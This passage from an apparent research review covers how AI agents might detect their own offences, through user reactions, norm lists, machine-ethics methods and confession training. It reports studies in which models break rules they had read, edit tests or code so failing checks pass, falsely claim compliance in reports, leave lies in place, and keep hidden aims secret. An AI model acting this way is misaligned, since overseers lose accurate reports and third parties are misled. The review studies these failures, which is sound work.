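*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) provided data for the next competition from 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both built on large language models. The data included 414 errors from the system's perspective, where it departed from its design, and 224 from the user's perspective, where someone interrupted to correct it. The distinction is similar to that between an error and an offence, although counting interruptions misses users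 who were annoyed but too polite to interrupt.

The organisers built two simple detectors for the teams to beat. In 20 test sessions, one caught about 40 per cent of the system's errors and raised 163 false alarms. The other caught 29 per cent of the errors from the user's perspective and raised 97 false alarms. The second detector was 97 per cent accurate when scored on three-second stretches of conversation, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored about the same, because only 3.33 per cent of the stretches contained such an error.

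The 2026 competition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of 45 people watching 46 videos of robots and humans. Something went wrong in 40 of the videos. The viewers were recorded on their own webcams, so lighting and camera angle varied. The organisers used a detector to predict from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. Its accuracy, averaged across videos with and without failures, was 50.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

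In another task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. A robot that could see from someone's face that they expected trouble might stop in time. Given one reaction from someone who expected trouble and one from someone who didn't, the organisers' detector would correctly tell which was which about 56 per cent of the time.

Three teams entered working detectors, and each beat the organisers' detector on at least one task, so current methods can do better than these figures. The people in the recordings were also watching other people's problems on a screen. A user whose own appointment has just become public might react more strongly or try harder to hide their reaction.

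Reactions may also change as offences accumulate. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, notes that reactions can be ambiguous and that repeated errors affect how people respond. Someone who winces the first time the assistant interrupts her may only sigh by the tenth, and a detector trained on first reactions could classify the sigh as a sign that she no longer minds.

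### Dissatisfaction in text conversations

A text chatbot can't see users' faces, but it can look for complaints, dislikes, rephrased requests and abandoned conversations. The last two are hard to interpret. People may rephrase a request because the answer was bad or because they have thought of a better question, and they may leave because they have given up or because they have what they need.

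Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies in three invented conversations. In each, a user called Alice marks an answer with a dislike emoji and then writes what is wrong with it. She asks whether the chatbot would have suggested nursing or teaching to a boy, questions the time of a reservation, or reports that an article it cited doesn't exist. The chatbot therefore doesn't have to work out that she is displeased, or why.

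Alice could object to the careers advice as soon as she read it, and she probably remembered when she had booked. She found out that the article didn't exist only because she looked it up. If she had copied the reference into an essay without checking it, she would have seemed satisfied. Ashktorab and colleagues included only mistakes that a user could plausibly detect, so they left out flattery. That was reasonable for a study of apologies, but a chatbot that relied on users' dissatisfaction would miss the kinds of mistake they left out.

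Delay is another problem, because a blame rule like the cleaning robot's looks for something that happened just as the user became upset. By the time Alice has searched for the article and come back, she may have asked about three other things. The chatbot would need to search further back in the conversation, and would then find more actions that might have upset her.

### Why most alarms could be false

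Even a good detector raises many false alarms if offences are rare. Suppose that the calendar assistant commits an offence in 2 per cent of its exchanges, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of offences but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the exchanges without one. These numbers are invented, and the detector is much better than the ones the ERR@HRI organisers built. In 1,000 exchanges, we would expect the following:

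| | Offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (about 27 per cent) are correct, so an assistant that apologised at every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

Catching more offences would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 20, only 29 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If the false-alarm rate instead fell from 5 to 1 per cent, about 65 per cent would be correct. Looking for a recent action could achieve this if it ruled out four in five false alarms without dismissing any real offences. The cleaning robot's results in room A suggest that this would be difficult when several possible causes occur close together.

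Assuming that the detector catches 90 per cent of offences is generous, because some offences provoke no visible reaction. If a fifth provoke none, as with the errors in Stiber and colleagues' studies, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the rest will find about 14 of the 20 offences, and about 23 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

Instead of apologising at each alarm, the assistant could ask the user whether it had done something wrong. At 50 exchanges a day, it would ask about three times a day, and she might tire of that within a week. The questions would bother her less if the assistant asked only when the possible harm was serious or when it had a specific action to ask about. She could answer "Should I have kept that appointment private?" in a second, and the assistant would learn something about her preferences even if she wasn't upset.

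### How well reactions reveal each kind of offence

Reactions are most useful for detecting breaches of social norms, because they often come immediately and the agent may have no other sign that a norm exists. When the assistant reads out the medical appointment, the user may flush or hurriedly change the subject. She may also hide her embarrassment because her colleagues are watching, but their faces might reveal the offence. The assistant would have to read several people at once, and somebody may be smiling out of discomfort.

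Reactions are a much worse guide to lies. If the assistant falsely says that the client has been warned, the user looks relieved because she doesn't know she has been wronged. If it admits that it sent nothing, she looks annoyed, and the admission is the obvious cause. An assistant that followed the cleaning robot's rule would apologise for the admission and give more weight to avoiding that reaction in future, so it would learn to lie. The user may be furious when she discovers a lie, but the assistant would then have to connect her anger with something it said perhaps weeks earlier.

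When goals conflict, a person's displeasure shows that they have lost out but not whether anyone has wronged them. If the assistant books a call in the user's free evening, she may be annoyed, while her employer, who asked for more meetings, is delighted. An assistant that watches only the user will conclude that it should never book evenings, while one that watches only the employer will see no problem. Watching both would reveal the conflict, but how strongly they feel doesn't show which of them was entitled to decide.

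A justified refusal may provoke the strongest reaction. If the assistant refuses to forge the director's approval and follows the cleaning robot's rule, it would correctly attribute the user's anger to its refusal, then become more willing to forge approvals. Asking the user whether it had done wrong would make things worse, because she would probably say yes. The director has the best claim to an opinion, but he doesn't know about the request.

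## Detecting an offence from the agent's own knowledge

An agent can detect some offences without seeing anyone react, by checking its conduct against social norms, moral judgements and the user's goals. The director can't react to a forged approval he hasn't heard about, but the calendar assistant can tell that something is wrong from the user's request and its own records, which show that the director never approved anything.

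An agent can also check an action before taking it, while it can still avoid the offence. However, it needs a standard to check against and enough information about the situation to apply it. The assistant that read out the medical appointment may have lacked both.

### Checking a conversation against a list of norms

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding norm violations in conversations with chatbots. It distinguishes human-human norms, which a chatbot can violate by giving its user bad advice, from human-AI norms, which govern how the chatbot treats the user. In Egypt, for example, leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation of the host, so a chatbot that tells a guest to finish everything violates a human-human norm. Some norms belong to both kinds, such as a Canadian norm against bringing up a person's wealth, relationships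 or politics uninvited.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write test prompts. Each norm gets 40, which vary the kind of request, the scenario and whether the prompt names the country. In some scenarios the user challenges the norm or tempts the chatbot to break it, and in one the norm is irrelevant.
2. Collect the chatbot's response to each prompt.
3. Show a language model the prompt and a list of norms, and ask which of them apply. This happens separately for human-human and human-AI norms.
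4. Show a second language model the response and the norms from step 3, and ask whether the response violates any of them. Under a human-human norm, a response counts as a violation only if it encourages, validates or justifies a breach by the user.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three chatbots in May and June 2025, using an existing collection of norms from many countries. The table shows how often the second model found a violation.

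| Chatbot | Human-human norms, country not named | Human-human norms, country named | Human-AI norms, country not named | Human-AI norms, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country improved Gemini's advice but not the other two chatbots' advice. All three violated fewer norms from Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than from China or South Korea. The rates don't measure how often these chatbots offend in ordinary use, because some prompts invite a violation. Human experts also haven't checked the judging models' decisions, so a low rate could partly reflect violations the judges missed.

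An agent could apply steps 3 and 4 to its own conversations, but step 4 can't detect a violation of a norm that step 3 missed. Suppose step 3 picks out the relevant norm 90 per cent of the time, and step 4 spots 90 per cent of the violations of the norms it receives. Together they catch 81 per cent of violations. In the medical appointment example, the input to step 3 would be the question "What comes next?" and a list of norms. If that input doesn't mention the colleagues in the room, nothing in it would lead the model to select a norm about discussing health in front of others. Even if the input did mention them, a national collection of norms might not contain the office's norm.

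### How well models know everyday norms

An agent without a list could rely on what its language model has learned about norms from text. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans had given each scenario, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The ratings came from 555 people, who had each rated 50 scenarios.

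GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's view by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people's ratings did. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, it still beat 553 of the people. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96 per cent.

The comparison favours the models because they had to predict an average, and the researchers averaged five answers from each model, while the participants each gave their own opinion once. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared norm. That is partly true, but the Oregon landlords in Bicchieri's example had one view of unmarried tenants and expected other landlords to have a different one. The participants might have done better if the researchers had asked them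 to guess the average too.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a norm breach in a story or a picture. It covers five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering, with six versions of a story about each. The character keeps the norm in some versions and breaks it in others, and bystanders may praise, advise or scold. In the most complicated version, a bystander also punishes the people who failed to react. GPT-4o wrote the stories and turned them into comic strips. Five models then answered eight questions about each of the 30 stories and 30 strips.

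GPT-4o did best, answering 98.75 per cent of questions correctly for text and 92.5 per cent for images. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92 and 76.66 per cent. The models had most difficulty when bystanders punished one another, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent. GPT-4o had generated the stories and images itself, but it also came first when the researchers repeated the littering test with another model's images.

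The drop from text to images matters for robots, which have to judge by sight whether someone is waiting in a line or just standing near it. The test was also easier than an agent's real task, because its norms are widely known and one of its questions is whether there is a violation. The calendar assistant has to notice a violation without being asked, while it is reading out an entry.

An agent can know that an act breaks a norm without knowing how much anyone will mind. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 450 everyday norm violations from 871 people. Each person read three scenarios and said how the violator and observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were close friends and family, acquaintances and colleagues, or strangers. Six models answered the same questions.

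The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. People expected strangers to do nothing in 60 per cent of responses, and close friends and family to do nothing in 22 per cent. When the researchers asked what observers should do, rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the violator. The models' predictions of whether observers would punish a violation were fairly good for close relationships but poor for strangers.

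This harshness was mainly in the models' predictions of how others would react. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them as less wrong. So an assistant built on such a model might correctly judge an interruption to be a small breach but wrongly expect everyone in the meeting to resent it. If it apologised whenever it predicted resentment, it would apologise too often, especially to people the user hardly knows. The study covered only American norms, and its participants may themselves have overestimated how readily others punish.

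### Explicit rules, learned judgement and computed guilt

Machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into software, offers several ways to check for moral wrongs. The oldest is to write rules and test each action against them. Traditional logic needs exact conditions, so it suits rules like "never send an approval that the director has not given" but not "don't stand too close".

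*SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles vague terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as "medium" to degree 0.7 and "low" to degree 0.5. The robot uses fuzzy rules to interpret the social situation, then checks whether an action is socially adequate before carrying it out. People who talked with a small humanoid robot found the version with these checks more enjoyable and trusted it more than a version without them. The rules concern manners, but a designer could have the robot check moral rules at the same point.

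Someone still has to write the rules for logical methods, which Chowdhury and colleagues regard as a main reason these methods have stayed in simplified environments. A language model can instead apply rules written in ordinary English. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has a model check a chatbot's transcript for clear violations of eight written norms, such as deceiving someone or violating their privacy. Refusing a plainly harmless request without justification can also count as a violation, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. But the judging model sees only the chatbot's responses, so it could miss a false claim such as "The message has gone out" when the assistant sent nothing.

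In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues released Delphi, a model they had trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements that people had made of everyday situations. It answered descriptions of acts with short verdicts such as "it's rude". These verdicts could take some account of circumstances. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong but killing one to save your child as okay. But the verdicts were also easy to distort with wording, and users found that adding a phrase like "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of a terrible act it had previously condemned.

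This sensitivity is a serious weakness when the agent describes its own act. The assistant could ask a model like Delphi about "reassuring my user about a client" or about "telling my user that I sent a message when I didn't". Both describe the same false report, but the model is likely to label only the second as wrong. An agent that has left the lie out of its description will therefore get a favourable verdict.

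Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam's "ethical adaptor", from 2009, begins after the act. They designed it for military robots, though they thought that the method could also apply to areas such as care of the elderly. Before using a weapon, the robot estimates the harm to civilians and their property. If the actual harm turns out to be worse, a number representing guilt goes up. In simplified form, with G for guilt:

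G after = G before + max(0, actual harm − expected harm)

"Guilt" here is a variable that restricts what the robot may do, so the robot doesn't need to feel anything. As guilt passes each threshold, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons, and above a maximum it is barred from using lethal force. Guilt can't fall during a mission, and only people can restore the robot's permissions afterwards.

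Suppose the calendar assistant expected reading out the medical entry to cause 1 point of embarrassment, but it caused 6. The assistant's guilt rises by 5. If the threshold for reading entries aloud is 4, the assistant must stop reading them aloud until the user allows it again. Stopping is a sensible precaution even before anyone knows which norm the assistant broke. But the assistant has to learn how much harm it actually caused, and it can see the user's embarrassment mainly in her reaction.

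The formula also misses deliberate wrongs. When the assistant lies about the message, it expects the user to form a false belief, and she does. Actual harm equals expected harm, so the assistant's guilt doesn't rise. In Arkin's wider design, a separate component, the ethical governor, checks acts in advance and blocks forbidden ones. The adaptor is better suited to unforeseen harm.

### When the agent already knows

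An agent that chose a lie because it would deceive someone already had the information a detector would look for, so the remaining problem is getting the agent to tell someone. A better detector doesn't help with this, because the agent's reason for lying is usually also a reason to keep quiet.

An agent may not always know that it has committed an offence. A long-running agent may replace its early work with a summary that omits a lie it told, and would then have to rediscover the lie from the record. An agent might also know all the relevant facts without recognising that its act was wrong. But in recent experiments, agents usually had both the rule and the facts available.

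*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, while the person who could add the second was away. The rule was either in an internal document or in the user's request. In half of these runs, the software also instructed the model to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

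With this pressure, the models broke rules stated in documents in 43.6 per cent of runs and rules stated by the user in 8.5 per cent. Without it, the figures were 32.2 and 4.7 per cent. Ignorance of the rule explains few of the violations. Under pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the model had opened the passage containing the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the model had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it.

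Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine the final reports from 178 violations. In 60 cases (34 per cent), the report falsely stated that the model had complied with the rule. Another 49 reports described the action without calling it a violation, and two omitted the action. Only 67 disclosed the violation, mostly with a justification. All 178 violations came from tasks on which the model had broken the rule only under pressure, so the proportions may not hold for violations in general.

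Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a similar gap between knowledge and disclosure. They gave seven models small programming tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the written specification. An honest agent would follow the specification, leave that test failing and say why. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts, by editing the test or changing their program to satisfy it.

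Two judging models found that the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the cheating attempts. Only 30 per cent of the reports explained the conflict clearly, and in 34 per cent of the attempts the agent recognised the conflict but its report omitted it or was misleading. Kimi K3 explained what it had done in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts and never gave a clear explanation. In many reports, the agent correctly stated that all the tests had passed but did not explain why.

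Calling all of this "cheating" may be a little harsh, because the instructions also said that the task would be accepted when every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification had priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 attempts. Some of the agents may therefore have misinterpreted an unclear instruction. That would be a reason to excuse their choice, but not their failure to disclose it.

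An agent can also confess to the wrong person. In an experiment from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent representing an employee called Alice argued in a work channel that she should not get a particular task. It claimed that she had never done a staged rollout (releasing software to a few users at a time), though she had told a colleague that she had done two. The agent then noted that it had made a factual error and could edit the message. It looked for a true statement that would support its case equally well, found none, and left the false claim in place. Others later repeated it. The agent was fully candid with Alice, but it had misled her colleagues.

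### Training models to confess

One response is to train disclosure separately from the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises work by OpenAI (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write a confession after their main answer. The training rewarded an honest confession regardless of how well the model had done the task, so that admitting a fault carried no penalty. The summary describes the rate of missed misbehaviour as low but gives no figure.

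Without this separation, a model's reports can become a worse guide to what it did, as happened in *HACKTRACE* (2026). The paper compares two penalties for cheating in models that learn to write code, one based on the model's own report of whether it had cheated and the other on a detector that learned from the model's behaviour. Under the self-report penalty, honest and successful attempts came to have an average cheating score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 under the detector, so honest work attracted a penalty.

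In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) taught GPT-4.1 to admit much simpler faults. Each of their 770 training examples contained a factual question, a right or wrong answer, and an honest reply when the model was asked whether that answer was true. They then tested the model on long tasks in which it had a hidden aim as well as the user's task, and instructions to keep the aim secret.

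The original model always denied having a hidden aim, so it missed every case. The retrained model nearly always admitted its hidden aim when it had one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of runs without one. The retrained model scored 0.98 and the original model 0 on a measure that combines missed cases with false confessions, where 1 is perfect. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

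Practice in admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over surprisingly far. But the retrained model was as likely as before to pursue the hidden aim, and it confessed only when asked. Because the aim came from its instructions, the model could also report what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it. The calendar assistant had no such instruction when it lied to its user, so the result may not apply to that case.

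The wording of the question also matters. Li and colleagues got fewer admissions when they asked about harm than when they asked directly about a hidden aim. Some of the aims were undesirable but not harmful, and the researchers suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful. A user would probably learn more by asking "Did you send the message before you told me you had?" than by asking "Have you done anything wrong?"

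Training one model both to do its tasks and to confess its offences could also make it worse at the tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on, which stays off while the model does its task. The drawback for an agent is that someone has to activate the add-on before it can report anything.

### Comparing a plan with the user's goals

To notice a goal conflict, an agent needs to know what the user wants, which she may never have said. It can infer her goals from her behaviour by asking which goals would make that behaviour likely. Suppose the calendar assistant considers two possibilities, that the user wants her evenings free or that she has no general objection to evening calls. It starts with a 30 per cent probability for the first. It assumes that she would decline an evening call 90 per cent of the time if she wanted her evenings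 free, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. She then declines three in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants her evenings free is now

(0.3 × 0.9³) / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.92

The assistant can then use this estimate to check its plan. In the earlier example, a call on Thursday evening scored 2 out of 10 for a user who wanted her evenings free. If it would score 9 for a user who didn't mind, its expected score is 0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 9, or about 2.6, while Friday morning scored 7. The employer's preference for Thursday therefore conflicts with what the user probably wants, so the assistant can ask before booking, even though she hasn't complained or stated a rule.

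The inference can go wrong if the true explanation is missing from the list. If all three calls were with a client who shouts at her, she might happily take an evening call with anyone else, but the assistant would still be 92 per cent sure that she wouldn't.

People's choices also don't always show what they want. If the user accepts a fourth evening call, the probability falls to 62 per cent. But if she accepted only because her employer had sent the invitation, her acceptance is weak evidence of what she wants. An agent can mistake its own influence for her preference. After six months of filling her evenings, the assistant could look at the calendar and conclude that she likes to work late.

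Asking her would avoid many of these mistakes, but it would also interrupt her. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies the ways that delegation to agents fails, lists both acting beyond what the user authorised and over-escalation, in which the agent asks for confirmation when it clearly should have gone ahead. Expected scores can help the agent decide whether to ask. If Thursday evening and Friday morning had expected scores of 6.8 and 7, the question would hardly have been worth the interruption.

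An agent can infer a goal correctly and still not be allowed to act on it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the models' most common justification for overriding a rule was the user's goal, which appeared in 83 per cent of the judged violations under pressure. Where a payment needed a second signature, the models correctly inferred that the user wanted it to go out. But she had no authority to waive the signature, so they served her goal at the expense of the person entitled to refuse.

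### Judging a described case and noticing one's own

The norm studies give a model a short description and ask for a judgement, but an agent partway through a task has only tool results and messages, and must itself raise the question of whether it has offended somebody. If it has, it may have to abandon the task or admit a fault.

Ozer and Nti's experiment shows how much a model's actions can differ from its judgements. Before the programming tasks, they described workplace dilemmas to the same models and offered each an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 dilemmas, and in the half where the judges recorded its reasons, it mostly gave moral ones. It then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts. The dilemmas and the programming tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect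 of acting rather than judging. Even so, a developer who relied on the model's answers to the dilemmas would have badly underestimated how often it cheated.

Models have some knowledge of their own tendencies. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes an indirect test of this. In one version, the researchers told models that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then recorded which language the models used. The models' self-assessments reflected their misalignment and changed when further training corrected it.

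An agent's knowledge of its own rules and internal states is patchy. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to avoid certain ingredients in its recipes raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent but lowered its score for stating the constraint from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. Such a model could follow or break a rule without being able to state it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a review of research on introspection in language models, cites a finding that the models' awareness of their internal states is limited, unreliable and dependent on context. It adds that even a reliable report doesn't make a system accountable, because accountability also requires answering challenges and revising what one has said.

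If the agent can't be relied on to notice its own breach during the task, its makers could have the same model review the transcript afterwards. Whether the review shares the original blind spot depends on why the agent went wrong. In the medical appointment case, there are three possible reasons:

- The assistant had no rule against mentioning health in front of colleagues. A review by the same model will probably miss the breach, because the model still has no such rule.
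- It had the rule but didn't know that anyone else was listening. A review will miss the breach if the transcript doesn't show who was in the room, and so will a review by any other model.
- It had the rule and knew about the colleagues, but gave priority to answering the question. A review has a good chance of finding the breach, since it no longer has a question to answer.

A model from another developer may help when the rule is missing, but only partly. Strimling and colleagues found that their four models tended to misjudge the same scenarios in the same direction. For example, three of them considerably underrated how appropriate it is to read in church, perhaps because they interpreted "reading" as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer whose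 errors are less like the agent's is more likely to catch what the agent missed.

Models may also judge their own work too kindly, a fault that *Babysitting AI Agents* lists as self-evaluation bias. Ozer and Nti guarded against it by using judge models from two developers and counting a finding only when both agreed. This made false accusations less likely, but it also let either judge block a true finding. For example, one excuse in the dilemma answers was to blame the people who enforce the rules. The Claude judge rarely identified this excuse, but a human coder accepted it in 11 of 12 cases where the judges disagreed.

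Some checks don't need a model's judgement. Lee and colleagues identified violations from the tools' logs and the final state of the system, and ignored what the models wrote about themselves. The calendar assistant's makers could detect the false report the same way, with a short program that compares every claim to have sent a message with the record of outgoing mail. It would catch the lie whether the assistant had chosen to tell it, forgotten it or never recognised it as a lie. But a check against the records would not flag the medical appointment, because the entry the assistant read out matches the calendar exactly.
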